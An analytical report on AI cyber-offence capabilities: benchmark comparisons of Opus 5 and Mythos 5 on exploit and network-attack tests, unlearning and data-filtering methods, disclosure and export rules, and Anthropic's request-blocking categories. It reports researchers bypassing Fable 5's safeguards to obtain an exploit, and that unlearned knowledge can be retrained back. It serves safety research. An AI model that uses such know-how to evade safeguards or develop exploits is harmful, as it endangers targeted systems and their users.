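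Anthropic's cyber results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 don't include this check. If their successes also cluster on two flaws, the 36-point gap may mostly measure how consistently each model can exploit those two. That consistency is valuable to an attacker, who often needs only one way in, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Mythos 5 understands exploitation more broadly than Opus 5 does. ExploitBench is a better guide to breadth because it assigns a flaw for each attempt, and the gap there is smaller.

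### What could explain the remaining gap

Attributing the 43.6 points to general skill and the remaining 36 to specialist training assumes that Mythos 5 had specialist training, which Anthropic has not said. The Mythos 5 card describes training on a mix of public internet text, licensed or private data and text generated by other models, followed by further training to make the model a well-behaved assistant. Neither that description nor the card's chapter on cyber capabilities states whether Anthropic trained the model on attacks. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the release, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

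Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 on cyber tasks. It doesn't say this about Mythos 5, which may mean that Mythos 5 did receive such training. But Anthropic attributed the cyber ability of the earlier Mythos Preview to general improvements, and the same could be true of Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 is also less specialised than the name suggests. Anthropic sells the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards that block cyber and biology work. At its release it was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, and it set records in coding, reasoning, vision and science as well as security. Part of Mythos 5's lead in exploitation may come from being a stronger model overall. Opus 5 is an imperfect comparison because Anthropic judges it no more capable overall than Fable 5 and describes it as ahead on some tests, level on others and behind on others.

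Results on ExploitGym suggest that endurance is one of the differences. In this test, built mainly by university researchers, a model must turn a known flaw into code execution. Anthropic used a version with 869 flaws, of which 502 are in ordinary open-source programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. On a slightly larger version, Cheng and colleagues found that successes within two hours rose from 15 for Opus 4.6 to 157 for Mythos Preview. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell behind when both had six. A model that runs out of useful ideas sooner would show this pattern, whether it lacks technique or the general ability to keep a long project on course.

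Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but it trained the model partly on text from public websites, which include explanations of vulnerabilities and exploits. The training data runs to May 2026, so it may cover some of the vulnerabilities used in these tests. Ordinary programming practice also teaches relevant skills, such as diagnosing crashes and fixing memory errors. The 43.6 points therefore measure what general training adds to a model that has already learned from text about exploitation. They don't show how the same model would perform if a developer had removed that text before training.

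Opus 4.8 may also be a low baseline for measuring Opus 5's improvement. Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber ability of Opus 4.7, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 found the newer model only somewhat more capable on most cyber tests. If some of that reduction carried over to Opus 4.8, part of Opus 5's improvement came from regaining ability that Anthropic had suppressed.

Finally, Anthropic built these models and also ran most of the tests. OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 are its own tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat them. In ExploitGym, the model being tested judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, which gives a lenient model an advantage. ExploitBench is less exposed to this problem because software checks each step automatically. Errors in judging could hardly account for the difference between 2 exploits and 99, but they could easily affect a comparison as close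 as 79.4% with 80.0%.

### Attacks on whole networks

Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) are the main independent evidence on Opus 5, which did about as well on them as Mythos 5. The tests use cyber ranges, the best known of which is "The Last Ones", a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

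AISI later tested early versions of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on this range and two others. "Doing Life" resembles the first range but adds basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine and signed network traffic. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system.

| Range | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Finished in 8 of 10 attempts | Finished in 6 of 10 | Similar to Mythos 5 in the later tests |
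| Doing Life (23 steps) | Reached step 22 | Reached step 21 | Reached step 21 |
| Cooling Tower | Not finished | Not finished | Finished in 3 of 10 |

AISI concluded that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are similarly capable of attacking small business networks with weak security once they have access. The difference between eight and six successes in ten attempts could easily be due to chance. On "Doing Life", Opus 5 got furthest on its best attempt but completed fewer steps on average than the other two. On "Cooling Tower", Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the oldest of the three. Results on these ranges do not consistently show that the Mythos models have a general advantage from specialist training.

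This is probably because the ranges test different abilities from the Firefox and V8 tests. AISI fills the ranges with weaknesses common in real organisations, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model has to notice these, keep track of what it has learned and recover from dead ends, but it seldom has to invent a way around a modern browser's protections. The real intrusions by Claude models relied on similar weaknesses. For an attacker trying to get into any poorly defended company, Opus 5's result on "The Last Ones" probably matters more than its shortfall on Firefox.

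The results on CyScenarioBench point the other way, since Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap in success rate between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, less than it did for full exploits in Firefox. The company Irregular built the test around multi-step operations based on real incidents. It includes defensive monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are with security. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't have read about them. On the nine challenges that Anthropic used, Sonnet 5 succeeded 3.3% of the time, Opus 4.8 24.4%, Opus 5 33.7% and Mythos 5 47.0%.

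Two tests of long, linked attacks disagree about whether Opus 5 keeps up with Mythos 5, and differences in their defences may explain why. AISI's ranges record the attacks they detect but don't respond, so a clumsy intruder can carry on. CyScenarioBench's monitoring does respond, so a model that plans badly or attracts attention may lose its access. In that case the gap would reflect judgement and planning, which are general skills, though knowing how defenders work would also help. With nine challenges, one or two that happened to suit Mythos 5 could also account for much of the gap. The choice of challenges clearly affects the scores. Epoch AI collected figures that Anthropic published when it released Mythos 5, in which Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench and Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%.

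Neither kind of test is good evidence of how models would perform against well-defended organisations. AISI's ranges are small, have no human defenders and give the model a foothold at the start, so it doesn't have to choose a target or break in. A company with a good security team would therefore be harder to defeat than the ranges suggest. But AISI also expects models to score higher with a larger budget for each attempt, so a well-funded attacker could get more from them than the ranges show.

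### Later models

If general training were enough on its own, later Opus models should keep catching up with earlier Mythos models, and the evidence so far suggests that they do. In the model card for Mythos 5.1, which came out after Opus 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests, including OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The next Opus model, Opus 5.5, then overtook Mythos 5.1 on the two tests in Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which gives Opus 5.5's results with safeguards off.

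| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |

Opus 5.5 scores higher than Mythos 5.1 on both tests and about eight or nine points lower than Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic also kept cyber training out of Opus 5.5, then declining to train on attacks only briefly delays a developer's ordinary models from reaching the level of its recent cyber models. If Anthropic did train Opus 5.5 on attacks, its lead over Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence about general skill, and Opus 5 remains the better test case.

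Among the tests with more than a handful of successes, Opus 5 had lagged most clearly behind Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, so the improvement there is notable. Comparing the three newer models on Firefox with the easiest flaws removed would be more informative, since deliberate practice is most likely to make a lasting difference in producing finished exploits. The table also can't be used to compare developers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has 61% on CyScenarioBench, but Anthropic notes that each company's score comes from a different set of tasks.

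## Attempts to remove cyber knowledge from models

Several research groups have tried to remove cyber knowledge from small open models. Their methods can lower a model's score on questions about attacks almost to chance while leaving its general knowledge nearly intact. But the groups did not test whether these models were worse at writing exploits or could still program. Filtering training data has worked well in biology and medicine, though nobody seems to have published a trial on cyber text. Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber ability of one leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, but there is no untreated copy to compare it with.

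### What WMDP-Cyber asks

Most of these studies measure success with WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 1,987 questions with four possible answers each, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Roughly 1,240 of the questions are about weaponization, for example what a piece of code does, what a captured network message contains, or what a well-known security tool is for. Another 454 cover exploitation and post-exploitation, and the rest cover background knowledge and reconnaissance.

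A multiple-choice test only requires the model to pick a letter. The model doesn't run a program, see an error or try again, all of which matter when it builds a real exploit. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning ability to use its knowledge.

Models with similar scores on WMDP-Cyber can differ widely in their ability to exploit real flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 55.3% on the benchmark, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, scored 52.0%. When Fang and colleagues gave both models descriptions of 15 real flaws, GPT-4 exploited 13 and Mixtral exploited none.

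A low score is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues checked whether the benchmark tracks more dangerous knowledge by using 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Scores on these matched the public scores both before and after unlearning, but all 122 questions were about biology, and the researchers reported no such check for cyber.

Some of the cyber questions are also harmless. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, read a sample of 128 and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. A method that lowers the score to 25% has probably removed some knowledge that every programmer needs.

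### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), along with the benchmark. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text and holds them steady for ordinary text, by minimising the two-part unlearning loss given earlier, L_forget + α · L_retain. Its two parts are:

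L_forget = average over hazardous tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M_old(t) denotes the original model's activations for token t at one chosen layer, and M_new(t) denotes the same activations in the model being trained. The vector u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. The weight α ranged from 350 to 1,600 depending on the model.

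The first term therefore pulls the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point. The activations become unusually large and hard for later layers to process. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a carefully chosen direction, but the researchers found that the effect came from the increase in size, so a random direction worked just as well. RMU changes only three layers of the model.

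The choice of text matters as much as the formula. For the cyber forget set (the text the model should forget), Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for offensive security topics, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical attack detail, and kept those rated 9 or higher. They also collected a retain set (text whose handling should stay the same) about databases, operating systems and web development. But RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because training on similar text partly retaught what the model was supposed to forget. They used Wikipedia articles instead, so the retain set contained little programming text.

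### What RMU removed

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models, removing biology and cyber knowledge together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last three rows are subjects within it.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
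| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College computer science | 50 → 49 | 63 → 57 | 64 → 67 |
| Computer security | 65 → 45 | 84 → 46 | 80 → 58 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The drop in biology looks about twice as large as the drop in cyber, but the models knew less about cyber to begin with. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance knowledge that disappeared:

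share removed = (before − after) / (before − 25)

For Zephyr, this gives 84% for biology and 83% for cyber, so RMU worked about equally well in the two fields, at least on these questions.

As a side effect, Zephyr lost half of its above-chance score in computer security and nearly all of it in virology. Its scores in general knowledge and college computer science hardly changed, so the damage was concentrated in the fields closest to the forgotten material. Defenders rely on knowledge of computer security, so a model that has lost much of it is unlikely to be much use to them.

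If anything, unlearning damaged knowledge of virology more than knowledge of computer security, so these results don't support the common view that biology is easier than cyber to separate from related benign knowledge. But the comparison is weak evidence about the two fields in general, because the researchers built the biology forget set from papers closely related to virology, and the Wikipedia retain set didn't specifically protect either subject.

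Li and colleagues included 408 chemistry questions in WMDP but chose not to remove chemistry knowledge from models, because they were less certain that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They did try to remove cyber knowledge, although they noted that it is often useful to defenders. They didn't report a measurement that would justify treating the two subjects differently, so their choice is weak evidence that cyber knowledge is easier to separate from general ability.

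One test of whether the knowledge was really gone used an automated search for prompts that bypass a model's refusals. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. The test covered only one biology question and one cyber question.

However, when the researchers applied RMU to another model, Mistral-7B, and then trained it on the cyber forget set, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They suggest that RMU may hide knowledge more than remove it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply RMU last, after any training that a customer has requested. This does not protect a model released for download, because users can train it further themselves.

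### The choice of forget set

A forget set has to represent the dangerous material without including too much of what the developer wants to keep. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several cyber forget sets on two open models. An earlier research team had gathered one of them by simple scraping and filtering from CTFTime, a site that collects write-ups of capture-the-flag tasks. Another was the GitHub collection from the WMDP paper.

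A third consisted of artificial textbooks. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini divide cybersecurity into ten topics, list points about each topic for four audiences from schoolchildren to PhD students, and write 4,000 short chapters. They kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

General ability was measured as the average percentage change in scores on MMLU, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and a trivia test. RR and ELM in the table are two other unlearning methods. RR, like RMU, alters the model's internal activations.

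| Unlearning method and model | Capture-the-flag write-ups | WMDP forget set | Artificial textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Mistral 7B | −37.8% | −1.8% | −2.4% |
| RMU, Llama 3 8B | −33.6% | −12.4% | −8.6% |
| RR, Mistral 7B | −27.0% | −33.3% | −1.9% |
| RR, Llama 3 8B | −28.7% | −0.4% | 0.0% |
| ELM, Mistral 7B | −13.6% | −8.4% | −6.8% |

The paper reports that Llama 3's general ability rose by 1.2% after unlearning the write-ups with ELM. This is probably a mistake, because the scores it gives for the three tests imply a fall of about 19%.

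Despite the damage they caused, the write-ups did not produce more forgetting than the WMDP forget set. With RMU on Mistral, the write-ups reduced the WMDP-Cyber score from 41.5% to 27.0%, while the WMDP forget set reduced it to 24.4%.

Most of the loss was in mathematics. In the same experiment, Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.2% to 4.5%, while its MMLU score went from 59.6% to 59.7%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have thought the model was unharmed. Each MMLU answer is a single letter, whereas a GSM8K problem requires several correct steps in a row.

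Write-ups explain how somebody solved a technical puzzle, often with code and calculations, so disrupting a model's handling of them may disrupt its step-by-step reasoning in general, as expected under the general-skill view. But RR with the WMDP forget set did the same kind of damage to Mistral, whose mathematics score fell to 3.7%, and almost none to Llama 3. The damage therefore depends heavily on the combination of method, model and text, and some of it may just be due to poor tuning.

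The textbooks' good results also have a less encouraging possible explanation. Textbook sentences mostly state facts about security, and WMDP-Cyber mostly tests knowledge of such facts. Unlearning the textbooks might remove the facts but leave the model's ability to work through a technical problem largely intact. The model would then keep its skill in mathematics and programming, but perhaps also in exploit development. Zhu and colleagues did not test programming or exploitation, so their results can't rule this out.

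Their experiments show that unlearning can avoid damaging a model's computer security knowledge, as measured by a question test. Mistral answered 66.0% of the computer security questions correctly before unlearning and 64.3% after RMU with the WMDP forget set. After RR with the same forget set, it answered 26.0% correctly.

### Methods that claim to spare computing knowledge

Easley and Farquhar designed their method, LIRA, to change how a model interprets a request, not only its answer. For unlearning, they train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a request concerns the forbidden topic. They then adjust the model's middle layers until the classifier can no longer tell, while a second term in the loss keeps answers to harmless requests the same. They retrain the classifier and repeat.

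LIRA's developers trained and tested it on questions and answers they generated from the WMDP text, because they found the original collection poor. Many documents were copies of GitHub pages with at most three useful sentences among menus and buttons. They used questions about ordinary computing for the retain set, which is a much harder test of side effects than general knowledge. They argue that a method that removes cyber knowledge by making a model worse at all computing tasks would probably never be used.

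On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, LIRA reduced the WMDP-Cyber score from 58% to 37%. That sounds less impressive than RMU's results, but Easley and Farquhar wanted the model to keep answering the harmless questions. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions in their sample and did as well as before on the 20 harmless ones, it would score:

(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

A model that answered all 20 harmless questions correctly would score about 37%. LIRA's result is at the top of this range. Training stopped when the score fell below 38%, so the result partly reflects the choice of stopping point.

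In the LIRA experiment, neither LIRA nor RMU caused measurable loss on the harmless computing questions or on MMLU. RMU reduced the WMDP-Cyber score slightly more, by 24 points compared with 21 for LIRA. LIRA did better on written answers, making correct answers to forbidden questions much less likely than RMU did and avoiding the nonsense that RMU often produced.

The paper claims that LIRA has no impact on harmless coding knowledge. In the cyber experiment, the evidence for this is how well the model predicts written answers about computing. Easley and Farquhar measured how well a model predicts secure code in a different experiment, which removed a hidden behaviour that made the model write insecure programs. They did not report whether the model with cyber knowledge removed could still write a working program or whether it had become worse at exploitation. They acknowledge that LIRA may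 only stop the model from expressing dangerous knowledge, without removing it.

A separate team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, starts from the conflict between forgetting and retaining. At each training step, there is one direction of change that would help the model forget and another that would help it retain. If the angle θ between these directions is greater than 90 degrees, progress on one goal undoes progress on the other. Their method, AGT-AO, adds a penalty when this happens:

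penalty = ((1 − cos θ) / 2)^γ if θ > 90°, and 0 otherwise

The number γ controls how quickly the penalty grows as the conflict gets worse. The method also searches for small changes to the model's activations that would bring the forgotten answers back, and trains the model to resist them. It delays this step until training has stabilized, because starting earlier can ruin the model.

On Zephyr-7B, AGT-AO reduced the WMDP-Cyber score from 44.0% to 25.3%. MMLU rose from 58.1% to 58.3%, college computer science from 50% to 51%, and computer security from 65% to 68%. The computer security result is a large improvement over RMU, which had cut that score to 45%. The increases in the two computing subjects mean little, because each subject has only about 100 questions.

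A method that removed only the dangerous knowledge should lower Zephyr's score from 44% to about 28%, by the same calculation as for Gemma. AGT-AO lowered it to 25.3%, so it may also have removed some harmless knowledge, or made the model answer this kind of question badly for another reason. The 28% estimate is rough because it relies on 20 harmless questions in a sample of 128.

The AGT-AO results on cyber consist of multiple-choice scores and sample answers, with no test of programming or exploitation. AGT-AO was better than other methods at preventing further training from restoring forgotten knowledge, but that test used facts about fictional authors. A model can forget an invented person's biography without losing anything it needs for other tasks, which is much less likely to be true of exploitation techniques.

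### Filtering the training data

Data filtering has produced stronger results, but in fields other than cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, some with text related to dangerous biology and some without. Their filter first checked every document against a list of words and let through those with fewer than two matches, which was more than 90% of them. A small classifier then decided which of the remaining documents to remove.

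The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough matches, which made up about 8% of the main training data. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities with either version.

Filtering's main advantage over unlearning was that it was harder to undo. A few hundred steps of further training can undo most earlier safeguards, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Adding a safeguard after training also made the filtered models less able to use dangerous information that a user supplied, but no combination of filtering and added safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

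Anthropic tried filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that this reduced the score on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, about a third of the above-chance score disappeared:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The effect is small but real, since each score is accurate to within about 0.4 points. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so filtering had little to remove. Scores for general knowledge, natural science, prose and code did not drop significantly. The code test measured how well the model predicted code, not whether it could write working programs, and there is little reason to expect text about nerve agents to teach programming.

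Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that is more accurate in tests does not always filter training data better. Of the six ways of recognising dangerous text they compared, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their test documents, but it cost too much to run on all the training data. They tried it as a second check after a cheaper classifier, and the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to choose the classifier.

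*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested the removal of individual tokens from training data, using medicine as the subject. Removing tokens did less harm to related knowledge than removing whole documents, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with roughly 7,000 times less computing power. Medicine is a useful stand-in because it overlaps heavily with ordinary biology, but it is mostly a body of facts.

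None of these studies filtered cyber text. Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers on the biology study, thinks filtering it may be difficult but is worth testing. No one seems to have published such a test since.

Removing cyber knowledge from models is likely to be difficult. Words such as "overflow", "injection" and "exploit" appear in bug reports, patch notes and programming manuals, so a word list would flag a lot of ordinary software text. A classifier would have to decide whether an explanation of a memory error mainly helps someone fix it or exploit it, and often it helps with both. Data for retraining a model on the removed knowledge is also easier to find than in biology. The WMDP paper built its cyber forget set by searching a public website for keywords, and anyone who downloads a filtered model could do something similar.

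But none of this shows that filtering would fail, particularly if the filter removed only detailed explanations of how to defeat modern protections.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's attempt with Claude Opus 4.7 is the closest thing to a removal trial on a leading model. The company disclosed that during training it experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber ability while keeping its other abilities. It has said little about its methods, so outsiders don't know whether it filtered data, used unlearning, avoided certain practice tasks or did something else.

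Opus 4.7 scored about the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on CyberGym, although it was better at programming. One could read this as a success, because cyber ability usually rises with programming ability and here it did not. But the scores mix two effects:

observed change = gain from general progress − loss from removal

A change of zero could mean that the removal cancelled a ten-point gain Opus 4.7 would otherwise have made, or that the removal did nothing and the model would not have improved on this test anyway. Telling these apart would require testing a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the removal, and Anthropic has not published results for one.

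The second possibility is realistic, since Sonnet 5's drop on CyberGym suggests that scores can stall or fall between versions for other reasons. CyberGym also doesn't require a full exploit, so even a clear drop would not show that the model had become worse at building one.

Results from later models are also inconclusive. Opus 4.8 improved only slightly, which would be consistent with a reduction that lasted for two versions. Opus 5 improved much more, but Anthropic may have stopped suppressing the ability, or general progress may have outweighed whatever it had done.

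### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would measure exploit development and ordinary programming in the same model, with and without removal. The researchers would start with one model and make two copies. They would remove exploitation technique from one, and give the other the same amount of extra training on unrelated text. Otherwise, damage from the extra training itself could look like an effect of removal. They would then calculate:

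effect on exploitation = exploit success of the control copy − exploit success of the altered copy

cost to programming = coding success of the control copy − coding success of the altered copy

| Exploit development | Ordinary programming | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | About the same | Technique is separable from general skill |
| Much worse | Much worse | The two share too much, or the method was clumsy |
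| About the same | About the same | The removal failed, the model didn't need the knowledge, or it worked the knowledge out again |

The researchers would also need a question-based test like WMDP-Cyber to separate the explanations in the last row. If the altered copy could no longer answer questions about a technique but still used it in an exploit, it had probably either derived the technique or retained it in a form that the questions didn't detect.

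The programming tests would have to include tracing crashes and repairing memory errors, because a model that has lost this ability might still do well on easy web tasks. The exploitation tests would have to record partial progress, as Lee and Brumley's do, to show whether the altered copy gets stuck where the specialist-technique view predicts.

The models in the unlearning studies are far too weak to test whether removing cyber knowledge makes a model worse at writing exploits. Most have seven to nine billion parameters, and even the eight much stronger public models in the main V8 test never reached arbitrary code execution. A model that can't write exploits before removal can't get worse at it. The test needs a model about as capable as Opus 5, so a leading developer would have to run it or give outside researchers unusual access.

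The comparison would also need many attempts. Suppose the control copy succeeds about half the time, roughly as Opus 5 did in Firefox, and each copy gets 250 independent attempts. Chance alone could then produce a difference of up to about nine percentage points between the copies. That would hide a drop in exploit success from 50% to 45%. The researchers would need more than 1,500 attempts per copy to have a good chance of detecting a drop that small.

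## What rules and safeguards try to withhold

Nobody has published a test like that, so the people who write security rules have relied on judgement. Rules for human researchers mostly hold back details of particular flaws and exploits, often for only weeks or months. AI developers leave general skill in their models and restrict what users may do with it, with exceptions for users they have checked. These choices show where experienced people think the danger lies, but not whether they are right, because an institution can withhold only what it controls, and a company that sells coding models has a commercial reason not to treat coding skill as the hazard.

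### Deadlines for disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes the details later. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch, and a fixed deadline, which many researchers have set at 90 days, discourages the maker from putting it off.

That limit is shrinking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with those it reports in January 2027. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

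Anthropic says the old norms assumed that makers fixed flaws at human speed and that other people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. It thinks neither assumption still holds, because one model is increasingly likely to find what another has found. If so, keeping flaws secret is already becoming less useful, as the general-skill view predicts. The older studies of rediscovery predate such models, so they can't confirm this.

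Anthropic will hold back the full technical details of a flaw for 30 days after a patch comes out, down from 45. This gives users time to install the patch, but it slows only attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch. By 2023, attacks often began within days of a patch, which means many attackers didn't need the details.

Anthropic also adjusts the timetable. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and agrees a schedule with the maker when the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that publication should depend on how easily defenders can apply a fix.

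### GitHub's dispute over exploit code

In early March 2021, Microsoft patched several flaws in Exchange, its mail server software, that attackers were already using. About a week later, a security researcher used GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, to publish code demonstrating an exploit. GitHub removed the code within hours because the flaws were recent and the attacks were continuing.

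Some researchers accused GitHub of removing the exploit to protect its owner, Microsoft, since it hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products. Defenders also use such code to check whether their own systems are vulnerable. Supporters of the removal replied that tens of thousands of servers still lacked the patch, and that a public exploit would help less skilled criminals attack them. Removing the code did little to stop groups that already had an exploit, but it could delay people who were waiting for one.

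GitHub asked for comments and revised its policy that June. It now explicitly allows people to publish exploits and malware for research, but forbids them to use the site as part of an attack, for example to deliver malware to victims. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict specific code to disrupt an attack in progress, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It removes the code only as a last resort.

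### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states to control exports of weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013, its members added controls relating to "intrusion software", which roughly means software that evades or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run outside instructions. One of their concerns was that companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

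The members put products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software on the list, but not exploits and malware themselves. They also listed the "technology" for developing intrusion software, which could include a written explanation of how an exploit works. Exporters needed a licence for the listed items, and the requirement had no end date.

The members' decision to include technology extended the controls to exploitation techniques, which caused much of the trouble. A researcher might have needed a licence to explain to a foreign software maker how to exploit a flaw they had found, and a company under attack might have needed one to send its analysis to colleagues abroad. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015, it received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and did not adopt the proposal. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest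 in Japan that year because complying with the controls was too complicated.

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept technique on the list of controlled technology but exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents. Objections to the controls had shown that defenders need to exchange much of the same knowledge as attackers. That overlap is also the main difficulty with removing the knowledge from a model.

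In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to whole AI models. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique.

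| Rule | What people may not freely get | Who goes without it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy from 2027 | Details of a flaw | Everyone except the maker and those helping to fix it | Usually up to 30 or 45 days, with full technical details following 30 days after a patch |
| Project Zero's policy | Details of a flaw | Everyone except the maker | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 |
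| GitHub's 2021 policy | A particular piece of exploit code | Usually visitors who have not logged in | While a widespread attack continues |
| Wassenaar controls of 2013 | Tools for intrusion software and technology for developing it | Foreign recipients, unless the exporter has a licence | No fixed end |
| US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The models themselves | Foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | 12 to 30 June 2026 |

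Rules about details tend to be short-lived because the details soon lose their value. The broader controls had no natural end and affected far more legitimate work.

### How Anthropic divides cyber work

AI developers mostly restrict activities. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories by how much each request would help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
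|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging physical equipment | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
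| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, patching, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic accepts that exploit development and penetration testing are part of a security professional's daily work. It blocks both because a request to a model usually doesn't show who is asking or whether they have permission.

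With Opus 5, Anthropic began letting anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. By default, the safeguards still block penetration testing, exploit generation, and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute programs. Anthropic reasons that a person with the source code is more likely to be the program's developer, while an attacker often has only the binary.

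This is a sensible rule for a company's private software but a weak one for open-source software, where attackers can read the source code too. Someone could use Opus 5 to find a flaw in an open-source library and then write the exploit without the model's help. The rule works only if writing the exploit is a substantial further obstacle, so Anthropic is treating the step from finding a flaw to having a working exploit as the source of much of the remaining danger. Supporters of the specialist-technique view would draw the line in about the same place. But Anthropic's reason is that exploitation helps attackers more than defenders, which could be true even if exploitation required no specialist knowledge.

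Reverse engineering shows the advantage of restricting what users do with a model instead of what the model knows. Li and colleagues proposed removing knowledge of reverse engineering from models. Anthropic leaves that knowledge in place and lets users take malware apart, but stops them from searching other binaries for flaws. The company can therefore sort requests without having to separate two kinds of knowledge inside the model.

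A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, first screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 then answers instead.

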